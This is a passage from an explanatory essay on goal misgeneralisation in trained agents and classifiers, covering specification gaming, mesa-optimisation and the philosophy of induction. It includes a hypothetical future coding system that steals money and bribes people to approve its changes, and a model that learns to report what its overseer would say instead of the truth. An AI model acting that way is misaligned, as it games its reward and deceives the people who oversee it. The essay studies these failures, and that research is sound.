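The researchers built these two games to provoke the failure. Shah and colleagues found another case in an agent that a different team had trained to study how agents learn from each other. The agent has to visit five coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world with obstacles. The correct order changes between episodes, and the agent has to discover it. It gets a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, a partner bot sometimes visited the spheres in the correct order and could disappear partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner and to continue in the same order once the partner was gone.

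Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed it from one wrong sphere to another, collecting penalties. It scored far worse than a random policy and worse than doing nothing, which would usually have earned 0 or 1. By Marklund and colleagues' baseline, this agent is harmful, while the CoinRun agent is merely useless. The agent receives its past reward as part of its input, so it had information that something was wrong.

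When the researchers flipped the same agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is a clear example of capability failure.

The anti-expert case clearly meets Langosco and colleagues' definition, because the agent is competent but earns a very low reward. It less clearly meets Shah and colleagues' own definition. They say the agent should notice the penalty and then explore to find the correct order. The capabilities they list for it are moving through the environment and imitating another agent, and neither includes working out an order from rewards and penalties. If brief tuning could not produce that skill, the case would be a capability failure under their definition. The agent was also trained to predict its partner's position, which pushed the network to keep track of the partner even though no reward depended on following it.

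### Tree Gridworld, where training never ends

Both definitions compare training with a later test. Shah and colleagues also describe an environment with no such division, in which the agent learns as it acts and nothing is ever reset. The agent lives on a 10 by 10 grid with up to ten trees and earns 1 for each tree it chops down. The chance that a new tree grows at each step depends on $n$, the number still standing:

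$$r=\max\!\left(10^{-6},\;0.3\times\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 11}\right)$$

The chance is 30% with ten trees, 22% with five, 9% with one, and one in a million with none. The best long-term policy is to chop slowly when trees are scarce.

The untrained agent moves at random and rarely chops anything, so the grid is usually full and chopping faster always earns more. "Chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible" both fit everything the agent has experienced so far. As its skill grows, it starts to clear the grid faster than the trees can grow back. Most copies of the environment lose all their trees, and the reward stays near zero for a long time. Eventually the agent learns to leave the last few trees alone, the forest recovers, and the agent settles into chopping mainly when seven or more trees are standing. In other runs, Shah and colleagues set the minimum growth rate to zero, and the agent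 wiped out the trees for good.

To apply their definition, they treat everything up to a given moment as training and everything after it as the test. When the reward first peaks, the agent's behaviour fits "chop as fast as possible", and by chopping so well the agent is about to create a situation it has hardly met before.

This is the least convincing of the four cases. At the peak, the agent has had very little experience of a nearly empty grid, so an equally good explanation is that it has not yet learned how trees grow, which would be a lack of skill rather than a wrong goal. Shah and colleagues list its capability as chopping trees at a given speed. By that description, the agent could chop sustainably just by slowing down, but knowing when to slow down is most of the task. The case does show that an agent can cause the change in its own environment. Continued feedback was enough to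 correct the agent as long as the trees could grow back.

### Four neighbouring concepts

Goal misgeneralisation is easy to confuse with several other things that can go wrong in training. One question separates it from each of them.

| Concept | Deciding question | In goal misgeneralisation | In the other case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability failure | Does the model still act competently in the new situation? | Yes | No |
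| Specification gaming | Does the unwanted behaviour earn a high reward? | No | Yes |
| Shortcut learning in classifiers | Does the model steer towards something over a series of actions? | Usually | No, it gives one answer per input |
| Learned inner optimiser | Does the network itself search through options and score them against an objective it contains? | Not necessarily | Yes |

Richard Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022) sorts competent but undesirable behaviour by how the original reward function would score it in the new environment. The simulated humanoid that fell forwards is an example of specification gaming. Its designers had chosen the wrong thing to measure, forward velocity, so falling earned a high reward. In CoinRun, by contrast, an agent that runs past the coin earns no reward.

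Whether behaviour in a new situation counts as goal misgeneralisation depends on how the original reward function applies there. This is obvious when the reward is for reaching a coin, but not when it is for human approval. Shah and colleagues give a hypothetical example of goal misgeneralisation in which a future coding system earns reward when people click a button to accept its changes to a program. In training, people click only if a change is useful. Later, the system steals money and bribes people to click. But if the reward function is "someone clicked the button", bribery earns a high reward, so this is specification gaming. If the function is "a programmer judged the change useful", bribery earns nothing, so this is goal misgeneralisation. We cannot tell from training which function was used, because every click followed an honest judgement and both functions would have given the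 same rewards.

Ngo recognises that large changes of environment make it harder to distinguish faulty rewards from goal misgeneralisation, and suggests looking at what caused the behaviour. The rewards were at fault if correcting a few of them during training would have prevented the behaviour, but the fault lies in how the model generalises if it would have been hard to change the rewards in a way that helped.

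Researchers disagree about where to draw the line between goal misgeneralisation and shortcut learning. Shah and colleagues count some image classifiers as cases of goal misgeneralisation, including one for skin lesions that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. They interpret its goal as detecting rulers. Langosco and colleagues are more cautious, because in classification it is hard to tell a wrong goal from a missing capability. The skin-lesion model's errors can be described either as skill at detecting rulers or as a failure to detect tumours. An observer can test an agent by blocking its path. If the agent finds another route to the same wrong place, it is capable but has the wrong goal. This test doesn't work on a classifier, which has no route to block. Abdel Sadek and colleagues distinguish the two by what the model has in effect learned,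 which is a shortcut reward function in goal misgeneralisation and a shortcut policy in shortcut learning.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues introduced the idea of mesa-optimisation, in which a trained network runs its own search, guided by an objective that arose in training. If that inner objective differs from the reward, the result can be goal misgeneralisation, and Shah and colleagues treat mesa-optimisation as one type of it. Langosco and colleagues treat the two as separate. An agent can misgeneralise without any inner search, and a network with an inner search could pursue the right objective by unacceptable means, or misbehave in situations it was trained on. Their experiments don't show that the CoinRun agent searches through options. Finding out would require looking inside the network, whereas the other three questions concern only behaviour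 and reward.

### Whether the training levels are part of the specification

Goal misgeneralisation supposedly happens even though the designers specified the task correctly. John Wentworth disputes this in *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020). In AI safety, *outer alignment* usually means choosing a reward that captures what people want, and *inner alignment* means getting the trained model to pursue it. Wentworth argues that a failure to generalise is an outer alignment failure.

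Training searches for the policy with the highest average reward over the training situations. If the resulting policy behaves badly after deployment, there are only two possible explanations. Either the policy does have the highest average, and that average was a poor stand-in for what the designers wanted, or it doesn't, and the training procedure failed to find the maximum. In CoinRun, running right earns the full reward in every training level. By this argument, the designers got the policy they asked for, which was one that does well in levels with the coin at the end.

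As an example, Wentworth treats evolution as a training process that rewards reproduction. A taste for birth control did not lower our ancestors' reproduction, because they had no birth control. It lowers reproduction now because the environment has changed, so Wentworth classes it as a failure of the specification.

One commenter replied that no training set contains every situation, so almost any failure after deployment would count as an outer failure and the category would no longer be useful. Wentworth answered that the training situations need not match the real ones, as long as the method still works under the changes that matter. In a later update, he attributed much of the disagreement to definitions. His critics used "outer" for the reward alone and counted generalisation errors as "inner". He accepted this division as reasonable but found the names misleading. He restated his claim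 as the view that a good reward, no generalisation error and complete optimisation together produce an aligned system.

The original argument is sound if "specification" covers the choice of levels, but there is a practical reason to keep the levels separate from the reward. An engineer who checked every reward the CoinRun agent received would find no mistake to correct, because the coin was always worth 10 and nothing else earned a reward. Fixing the agent's behaviour would require different levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make this separation in their mathematics by holding the reward function fixed and varying only the mix of levels. The same proxy policy then counts as fully trained under one mix and as inadequate under another.

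Wentworth's two-way split also gives odd results near the boundary. If the coin is always at the end of the level in training, an agent that runs right is optimal there, so its later failure is classed as a specification problem. If the designers move the coin in one level out of a thousand, the same agent is very slightly less than optimal, and the same failure is classed as an optimisation problem, even though the agent's behaviour is the same and its training has barely changed.

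The objection still partly applies to the phrase "correct feedback". Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable even in the rare levels that separate the two goals, but concede that it may not be in practice. Designers have not checked their reward function in situations they never thought of. In CoinRun the reward generalises without effort, but for a task judged by people, adding the missing situations could expose mistakes in the reward too.

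### What the word "goal" adds

Another objection is to the word "goal" rather than to the experiments. The CoinRun agent ran to the right, but saying that it had the goal of running right seems to add an inner purpose that nobody observed.

Used loosely, the word "goal" adds nothing, because any policy is optimal for some reward function, as a commenter on Ngo's essay noted. An agent stuck in a corner is perfectly successful if its goal is to stand there. Both standard definitions guard against this. Shah and colleagues require a non-trivial task, and Langosco and colleagues spread a limited amount of prior weight over the objectives. But both safeguards depend on which goals the observer thought to include, and few observers of the maze agents would have included a single colour channel as a possible goal.

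Ngo prefers a stricter definition of goals for advanced systems. He defines a policy's goals as internal representations of features of outcomes, stored in its weights and strongly correlated with its estimates of how valuable those outcomes are. Under this definition, a policy without such estimates, explicit or implicit, has no goals and is neither aligned nor misaligned. Alex Turner (2022), in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, likewise warns of "teleological confusions" when people describe agents as wanting to optimise the quantity they were trained on. He prefers to see that quantity as a chisel that shapes the network.

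It seems doubtful that CoinRun meets the stricter standard. The critic, the only part of the network known to estimate value, rated the wall highest, but the policy ran through the wall. The agent's behaviour may not require an objective even in the weaker sense. "Keep right, and jump when something is in the way" could be a table of responses to whatever lies ahead, which Orseau and colleagues call a device. The agents-and-devices formula could in principle be used to tell whether the agent is a device, but nobody has been able to compute it for a game this large.

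But describing an agent's goal in the behavioural sense lets us predict what it will do in new situations, which a list of its past moves does not. CoinRun levels differ in layout, so no fixed sequence of moves would get an agent through a new one. The prediction "it will get to the right-hand end and miss the coin" is correct for most levels the agent has never seen, and someone deciding whether to deploy the agent needs that prediction whether or not the network contains anything resembling a purpose. Such predictions can also be wrong, as "it will stop at the wall" was. A goal in this sense is a hypothesis about which features of a new situation will change what the agent does.

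## Why the learned pattern is not a logical error

In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, Cotra argues that a model can end up with a goal its designers did not intend without drawing a wrong conclusion from its training. She asks the reader to imagine made-up objects called "thneebs", all red and all the same shape, and then two new objects, one with the thneeb shape but another colour, and one that is red but has another shape. Most people would call the first one a thneeb, while a neural network trained on the red thneebs would probably choose the second. Cotra sees "no logically-deducible error" in the network's choice, though programmers who expected it to learn the shape might call it a failure. In her view, the network and the programmers started from different assumptions, and nobody can prove that the human ones are correct.

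She makes the point in a few sentences. For the maze agent that trained on yellow lines and then went to a yellow gem, the full argument has five premises:

1. Training scores an agent only on the situations it meets.
2. In those situations, "go to yellow things" and "go to lines" prescribe the same acts.
3. So nothing that happens in training contradicts either rule.
4. Both rules go beyond the evidence by the same kind of step, from cases the agent has met to cases it has not.
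5. A logical error would need a contradiction, or an invalid step that the rival rule avoids.

If all five premises are true, an agent that learns colour instead of shape has made no logical error. The first premise is more certain than the others because it follows from the policy-gradient update, which has no term for a maze the agent never entered.

### Exact ties and near ties

The second premise is exactly true of the yellow-line mazes, where the line is the only yellow object, but only roughly true of many other training tasks. Langosco and colleagues trained another maze agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. They then weakened the link in training by placing the cheese at random within an upper-right region, whose size they varied from 1 to 16. As the region grew, the agents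 did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. But they kept relying on location until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising because the corner had become an imperfect guide to the cheese.

Two rules could explain the result. The first is to go to the corner, which would miss the cheese in many of the training mazes, so training would contradict it. The second is to go to the upper right part of the maze and then look for cheese, which would find it every time because the cheese was always in that region. Even when the region is large, this second rule does as well in training as "go to the cheese". The agents' scores in the fully random mazes do not show which rule they learned, so the experiment is weaker evidence than it seems that agents keep following a rule after training has contradicted it.

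The toy agent with two weights, $w_c$ for colour and $w_h$ for shape, makes the difference between an exact tie and a near tie precise. In an exact tie, training never changes the gap between the weights. Suppose the designers add a few mazes in which the agent reaches a fork, with a yellow gem on one side and a red line on the other, and only the line earns the reward of 10. If the agent picks the line with probability $p$, and the step size is $\alpha$, one such maze changes the gap on average by

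$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(w_c-w_h)\right]=-20\,\alpha\,p(1-p).$$

The gap now shrinks, so enough training would correct the agent, but the correction can be slow. The value of $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for an agent with no preference and 0.0099 for one that already goes to the gem 99% of the time, so each fork changes the second agent's gap about 25 times less. The second agent rarely reaches the line, so it rarely receives the reward that would change its preference.

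The argument is therefore limited when the learned rule earns slightly less reward in training than the intended one. The learned rule is then worse as measured by reward, and an engineer can point to the mazes where it falls short. An agent that averages 9.99 out of 10 performs slightly worse than the best possible agent, but its rule still involves no contradiction.

### Evidence that training did not use

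The third premise is that nothing in training contradicts either rule. Monster Gridworld, an environment built by Shah and colleagues, shows that this depends on what we mean by a rule. It is a 14 by 14 grid that starts with five apples, five monsters and five shields. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. The monsters chase the agent and sometimes move twice in a turn. Shields give no reward, but when a monster runs into an agent that has one, both the monster and the shield disappear. The best policy is to concentrate on shields while monsters remain, and on apples once they are gone.

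The researchers trained some agents in episodes of 25 steps and others in episodes of 100 or 200 steps, then tested them all for 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so the agents trained on 25-step episodes had hardly ever seen a grid without them. In the longer test, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when they could have been collecting apples. Their behaviour fell somewhere between "always prefer shields" and the intended rule. Agents trained for 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained for 200.

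In this case the rewards contained enough information to tell the two goals apart. Even in the short episodes, the agents ate some apples and received a reward of 1 for each, but they never received any reward for a shield. However, a policy that always preferred shields still did well in 25 steps, and Shah and colleagues point out that this is enough to make goal misgeneralisation possible.

An agent can follow the rule "collect shields whenever you can" without believing that shields earn points. Following the rule loses little reward when episodes are short, and the training procedure adjusts the policy according to what its behaviour earns, without checking whether the agent has a correct account of the reward. A person who saw in the log that shields earn no points and still insisted that they do would be reasoning badly. We can't accuse the agent of the same mistake without evidence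 that it holds such a belief, and its behaviour alone is not enough evidence. The agent in Keys and Chests is a similar case, since it hoarded keys even though it had earned rewards only for opening chests.

In the yellow-line maze, the third premise is true in both senses. Every reward of 10 came from an object that was both yellow and a line, so the log is equally consistent with yellow objects giving reward and with lines giving reward.

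### How many rules fit the evidence

The fourth premise compares two inferences: "every object that gave a reward was yellow, so every yellow object will give a reward" and "every object that gave a reward was a line, so every line will give a reward". Both are deductively invalid because their premises cover only the objects met so far, while their conclusions cover all objects.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, show by counting how little the evidence determines about unseen inputs. Suppose there are $n$ possible inputs and $k$ possible outputs, and a learner has seen the correct output for $m$ of the inputs. Then $k^{\,n-m}$ rules fit everything it has seen. For any unseen input, these rules divide equally among the possible outputs, with $k^{\,n-m-1}$ rules for each. The four rules that fit the yellow-line maze are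 a small example, with two possible responses and two unseen objects. Two of the rules lead to the gem and two do not, and the same is true of the red line.

Their own example uses the whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps round after 18 as a clock does after 12. The learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to say where 0 goes. Most people would guess the rule $f(x)=x$ and answer 0. But the rule

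$$f(x)=x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$$

fits the three observations just as well, because the added product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, and it sends 0 to 9. About 288 quintillion rules fit, and every answer from 0 to 18 has equally many of them on its side.

Results of this kind are known as no-free-lunch theorems. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published the first ones for machine learning in the 1990s. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a small example. Someone tries to predict on three successive mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the days before. Whatever method the person uses, it makes no mistakes in one of the eight possible histories, one mistake in three of them, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. Averaged over all eight, every method is right half the time, even one that always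 predicts the opposite of what happened the day before.

Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that giving every history the same weight, as this average does, amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. If all eight histories are equally likely, each morning is an independent coin toss, and yesterday's oatmeal carries no information about today's. They do accept the more modest conclusion that no method which uses only data can succeed in every possible world, so every such method needs an inductive bias.

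The counting argument therefore supports the fourth premise only in part. It shows that more than one rule is always consistent with the evidence. But if consistency were the only standard, an agent that went to yellow lines throughout training and then walked into walls as soon as training ended would have made no error either, because its rule also fitted everything it had seen. Most people would say that this rule has a fault that "go to yellow things" does not, and philosophers have spent decades trying to explain what that fault is.

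### Grue

The best-known version of the problem comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, a set of course notes (Speaks, 2006), presents it with the invented word *grue*. An object is grue if it is green and someone has observed it before now, or if it is blue and nobody has. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If a thousand green emeralds are a good reason to expect the next one to be green, the same emeralds seem to be an equally good reason to expect the next one to be grue. But an unobserved emerald is grue only if it is blue.

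The date in the definition of "grue" doesn't show that the word is artificial, because "green" can be defined with a date too. Goodman showed this by defining a partner word, *bleen*, for things that are blue and observed before now, or green and not observed before now. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define "green" as "grue if observed before now, and otherwise bleen", so for them "green" would be the word with a date in its definition. The two pairs of definitions have the same form, so their form doesn't show which pair is the natural one.

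Lauc (2018), in *How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?*, argues that the theorems are a mathematical version of this riddle. Their proof takes any concept $C$ that a learner gets right and constructs a rival,

$$C'(x)=\begin{cases}C(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is in the training data}\\ 1-C(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The learner receives the same training data in both cases, so it gives the same answers, and whatever it gains over guessing on $C$ it loses on $C'$. Every "green" concept has a "grue" counterpart. Computer scientists usually trace the theorems to David Hume, who asked whether past experience gives us any reason to expect the future to resemble it. Lauc thinks Goodman is the better match, because the problem is that past experience supports too many conclusions.

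Goodman's own solution, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), was that when two predictions conflict, we should prefer the one whose term is better *entrenched*, meaning that people have used it in more past predictions. People have used "green" in a great many predictions and "grue" in almost none, so "green" is better entrenched. This fits his general view of justification. As Speaks explains, Goodman held that even the rules of deduction are justified only by their agreement with the deductions people accept.

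Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, looks for the answer in facts about the world instead. If "grue" and "green" were symmetrical in every respect, so that every fact in science had an exact counterpart in the other vocabulary, the two vocabularies would probably describe the same world, as inches and centimetres describe the same lengths. Neither would then be the wrong choice. In ordinary life, the symmetry fails. Gems of one type generally share their physical properties, including colour, and no similar fact holds for grue. That fact about gems justifies expecting future emeralds to be green. Norton believes that all good inductions depend on local facts like this one and that no universal rule of induction exists.

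In *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, Thorn and Schurz (2024) give a third answer, based on which predictions would be reliable under ideal conditions. They assume that the sample is random and that examining an object does not alter its own properties, such as its colour. Suppose there are 1,000 emeralds, all green, and someone examines 100 of them at random. The share of green emeralds is the same in the sample as outside it, but all 100 examined emeralds are grue and none of the other 900 are. The same would happen with any other choice of 100, so the share of grue emeralds in the sample is never a reliable guide to the share outside it.

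### Colour and shape are both ordinary properties

These answers explain what is wrong with the agent that walks into walls once training is over. Its rule, like "grue", depends on whether a case appeared in training. So does the rule "go to things that were in training and are yellow, or were not in training and are red". But a rule based on colour and a rule based on shape both pass the tests that exclude such rules.

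| Test | Yellow | Line-shaped | Bright in the green channel | Yellow if met in training, otherwise red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have people often used the property in predictions? | Yes | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Would a training object still have the property if it had not been in training? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

So the fourth premise holds for the two rules it concerns. Induction has standards beyond consistency, but the ones that rule out "grue" give no reason to prefer a rule about lines to a rule about yellow things.

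The rule about the green channel, which fits many of the maze agents better than "go to yellow things" does, fails only Goodman's test. That test is based on human habits, and there is no reason to expect an agent that receives its picture as three grids of numbers to share them. Still, an unusual sense does not justify every conclusion. Thorn and Schurz imagine a woman, Tamara, whose sensor tells her only whether things are grue. She finds that all the emeralds she examines are grue, then learns that the date in the definition has not passed. They argue that she should then infer that her emeralds are green and expect the rest to be green too. "Bright in the green channel" does not have the fault that makes "grue" unreliable for Tamara, because an object's brightness does not depend on whether the agent has encountered it.

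The guarantee that Thorn and Schurz offer assumes random sampling. The 100,000 training mazes were a random sample of mazes with a yellow line, not of any collection that included gems and red lines, so the guarantee does not extend to the test mazes, whether the agent goes by colour or by shape. If one in every thousand mazes in the collection had contained a gem and a red line, a random sample of that size would have included about a hundred of them.

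Norton's approach could favour one of the two properties, because local facts differ from place to place. Mugs come in many colours and are still mugs, so someone who has learned the names of ordinary objects has good reason to expect "thneeb" to refer to a shape. Cotra writes that people choose the shape because they are used to shape mattering more. Their choice reflects experience as well as a starting assumption. A network trained only on thneebs lacks that experience, so the person's guess has better support than the network's.

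Ebtekar and colleagues reply that past experience of learning is itself a limited set of cases, so the counting argument applies to it as well. Even for someone who has seen the full solutions to many earlier problems, each possible solution to the next one has equally many possible continuations. Cotra is therefore right that nobody can prove the human assumptions correct from nothing, but we rarely reason from nothing, and an assumption can be reasonable without being provable. In the maze, it is hard to find any local fact that favours shape. The researchers chose the yellow line to create an ambiguity, and colour is a better guide than shape for ripe fruit or traffic lights.

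It is fair to criticise these agents, many of which showed strong preferences, for settling on one rule. A careful reasoner who knew only that yellow lines earn reward would be unsure about yellow gems and red lines, and might ask for help. But the same criticism applies to an agent that always goes to the red line, so it is not evidence that colour was the wrong choice.

### A theorem about tied goals

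Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the core of the argument into a formal result. They describe the designers' goal by a utility function $U$, which gives a score to each outcome, and consider another goal $\tilde U$. Let $\mathcal S$ be the set of conditions available for training. Their lemma makes three assumptions:

- The two goals are tied in training. Under every condition $\sigma$ in $\mathcal S$, exactly the same policies are best for both:

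$$\arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[U]=\arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[\tilde U]$$

- The goals diverge substantially elsewhere. Under some other condition, every policy that is best for $\tilde U$ does very badly by $U$.
- The training method is indifferent. It may produce any agent that acts optimally by $U$ under all the training conditions.

The method may therefore produce an agent that misgeneralises. In the proof, an agent pursues $\tilde U$ perfectly under all conditions. Because of the tie, it also acts perfectly by $U$ throughout training, so the method provides no basis for rejecting it. Once conditions change, it continues to pursue $\tilde U$ and does very badly by $U$.

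The yellow-line maze fits the first two assumptions if $U$ is "reach a line" and $\tilde U$ is "reach a yellow thing". The third is doubtful because the inductive biases of real training methods might reliably favour the intended goal even though the reward does not. The lemma proves that the bad outcome is possible but gives no probability for it. It also covers only exact ties. In Monster Gridworld, the best policy for collecting shields is not the best for earning points, so the lemma does not apply, yet the agents still misgeneralised.

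Friedl and colleagues use the lemma to study honesty. Suppose a model learns to judge whether code is correct, and a human engineer marks its answers. All the engineer's marks in training are right, but some later code contains faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. The rules "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" both earn full marks in training but give different answers about the subtle faults. If the engineer makes mistakes in training that the model can learn to predict, the second rule earns more reward. This would not be goal misgeneralisation, because the feedback itself was wrong.

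### Following a rule and breaking it

Goodman's problem concerns what to expect next. Saul Kripke raised a related problem, about which rule someone has been following, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a person who has never added numbers as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. Kripke's sceptic suggests that by "plus" they had always meant *quus*, an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise, so the right answer was 5. All the person's earlier answers fit both operations, so their past use of the word doesn't settle which one they meant.

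Kripke argued that the person's disposition to answer 125 does not settle the matter, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. We can predict from a disposition what someone will answer, but the question is what they ought to answer to be faithful to what they meant.

A trained policy's weights fix the probability of every move in every maze, including mazes it has never entered, so they determine how the agent will behave in a maze with a gem and a red line. But they don't determine whether going to the gem is correct or mistaken. To call that choice an error, we have to apply a standard from outside the weights, and there are several we could use.

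Shah and colleagues distinguish what the designers want, the objective they build into the system, and the objective that best describes what the system does. The last can be judged by four standards: the designers' wishes, the reward in training, the reward in later use, and logic. The reward, which is the built-in objective here, counts as two standards because the same pattern is rewarded differently in training and in later use.

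| Standard | Yellow-gem agent | CoinRun agent | Monster Gridworld agent trained for 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic: no contradiction or invalid step that the intended rule avoids | Met | Met | Met |
| Reward in training | Met | Met | Met, or nearly |
| Reward in use | Depends on how the reward extends to new objects | Violated | Violated |
| Designers' intention | Violated only if they wanted lines | Violated | Violated |

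The CoinRun agent is the clearest case, because the coin gives a reward of 10 wherever it lies and the agent runs past it. For the yellow-gem agent, even the reward is unclear. The agent was trained with a reward for reaching a yellow line, then tested in mazes that had a yellow gem and a red line but no yellow line. Taken literally, the training reward gives nothing for either object, so the agent loses nothing by choosing the gem. If the reward is for reaching any line, the agent misses a reward of 10 by choosing the gem, and if it is for reaching anything yellow, the agent gets 10. All three versions give the same reward in every training maze.

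So the yellow-gem agent does not definitely violate any of the four standards. It violates the last two only if the designers wanted lines and would have extended the reward accordingly. Designers who wanted a line-fetching agent and got a gem-fetching one can reasonably complain that it does not do what they wanted, but that complaint relies on information that was not in the training mazes.

### Whether a policy draws inferences

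The fifth premise assumes that the agent could make a logical error, which is doubtful. A logical error is a mistake in inferring one statement from others, whereas the maze agent's network takes in an image and produces probabilities for four moves. If the policy draws no inferences, the argument's conclusion is still true, but for the less interesting reason that the agent can't make logical errors at all. The same would be true of an agent that learned the intended rule.

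The training process is a better candidate, since it starts with data and ends with a rule. Sterkenburg and Grünwald likewise treat a learning method as a mapping from possible data to conclusions. Ebtekar and colleagues show how closely such a process can resemble statistical inference. They imagine an enormous population of creatures, each born with a fixed rule for turning one number into another. Every day the creatures receive a number, and those that give the wrong answer die. After three days, the survivors are the creatures whose rules fit all three observations. The proportion of survivors with each rule matches the probability a statistician would assign to that rule after taking the original proportions as a prior and updating on the same observations with Bayes' rule.

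Each creature in this story keeps the rule it was born with, so none of them learns anything. Only the population changes, and that change resembles inference. Whether the survivors do better than chance on the fourth day depends on which rules were common at the start. If every possible rule was equally common, they do no better than chance.

Training a network adjusts one set of weights step by step instead of discarding creatures from a population, but the division of roles is similar. If any step in the maze experiment counts as an inference, it is the training, and the policy is its conclusion. A conclusion can be false without any error in reasoning. Either "yellow things give reward" or "lines give reward" could turn out to be false in the next maze.

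Some models do draw inferences. A language model that writes out its reasoning can contradict itself or take an invalid step, and a reader can point to the line where this happens. But such errors can occur whichever goal the model has learned, and a model that has learned the wrong goal can reason towards it without making any.

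## Patterns that people find irrelevant or meaningless

Even if a model makes no logical error when it learns an unintended pattern, people may object that the pattern has nothing to do with the task. They might say a pneumonia diagnosis should depend on the patient's lungs, not on which hospital took the X-ray. "Irrelevant" can mean at least four things here, and a pattern can be irrelevant in one sense but not in another.

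- **Causally unconnected:** the pattern neither causes the thing the model has to detect, nor results from it, nor shares a cause with it.
- **Local:** the pattern predicts the right answer in the training distribution but not in the places where people will use the model.
- **Imperceptible or nameless:** people cannot see the pattern, or have no word for it.
- **Unwanted:** people can see the pattern and it goes on predicting the right answer, but they want the model to use something else.

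The best-known examples are classifiers trained on labelled images, which can learn unintended patterns in the same way as agents trained by reward.

### Snow, wolves and tanks

In an often-cited example, a classifier tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately caused this by hand-picking 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. A network that Google had already trained converted each photograph into numbers, and the researchers trained only a simple classifier on those numbers. On 60 further photographs, the classifier answered "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal's colour or pose.

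The researchers trained this bad classifier intentionally to find out whether people could spot the fault. They showed ten of its answers, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the researchers showed them which parts of each image had led to the answer, only three students trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

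In these photographs, snow had no causal link to the species. It appeared with wolves only because the researchers had chosen the pictures that way, so the pattern was local too. The experiment shows that a classifier will use a perfect cue when given one, but it doesn't show how often classifiers come to rely on backgrounds by accident.

Networks can also learn irrelevant cues that nobody planted. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) examines how a robust version of the image network ResNet50, one that is harder to fool with small changes to an image, distinguishes Siberian huskies from Alaskan malamutes. Most of the features that mattered were parts of the dog's head, but grass and the tops of human heads also had an influence. Pasting a person into sixty photographs lowered the network's average score for "husky" from 0.377 to 0.265, while pasting in a blank patch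 lowered it only to 0.342. The person's effect was much weaker than that of the snow.

An older story has even less evidence behind it. In the usual version, army researchers trained a network to find tanks in photographs, but it learned to recognise the weather instead. The essayist Gwern Branwen collected many versions in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and found that they contradict one another. The network detects clouds in some versions, and shadow angles or differences in how the film was developed in others. Some versions have it distinguish tanks from empty forest, while others have it distinguish American tanks from Russian ones. Gwern found no original report and concluded that the event probably never happened. The most likely origin is a question Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s about some early research, though the researchers had built their training set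 to avoid the problem. Gwern also found a 2017 article that retold the snow experiment as a genuine mistake, so that story may be turning into a legend too.

### Cues that stop working elsewhere

Ribeiro and colleagues also describe an unplanned failure in a classifier they trained to tell messages in a Christian discussion group from messages in an atheist one. It correctly classified 94.0% of new messages but only 57.3% of web pages about the same two subjects, where guessing would get 50%. The messages contained clues such as header lines and authors' names, which are little help with web pages. After the researchers removed many of these clues by hand and retrained the classifier, its accuracy fell to 88.6% on the messages but rose to 69.0% on the web pages. Choosing between the two classifiers by their accuracy on new messages would therefore have meant choosing the one that was less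 accurate on the web pages.

An author's name has some causal connection with the subject of a message, since people who often post in an atheist group tend to write about atheism. The names were a local pattern, because they predicted the subject only of messages from the same groups as the training data. They worked on messages from those groups that the classifier had never seen, so it was not just memorising individual messages.

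The same distinction explains the best-studied medical case, which involved two separate networks, although people often describe it as a single pneumonia classifier that recognised the hospital. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

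They scored their classifiers by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients only by hospital had an AUC of 0.861 on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH combined, because about 92% of the test images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. The rule gives only two scores, one for each hospital, so its AUC is the average of these two shares, or about 0.86.

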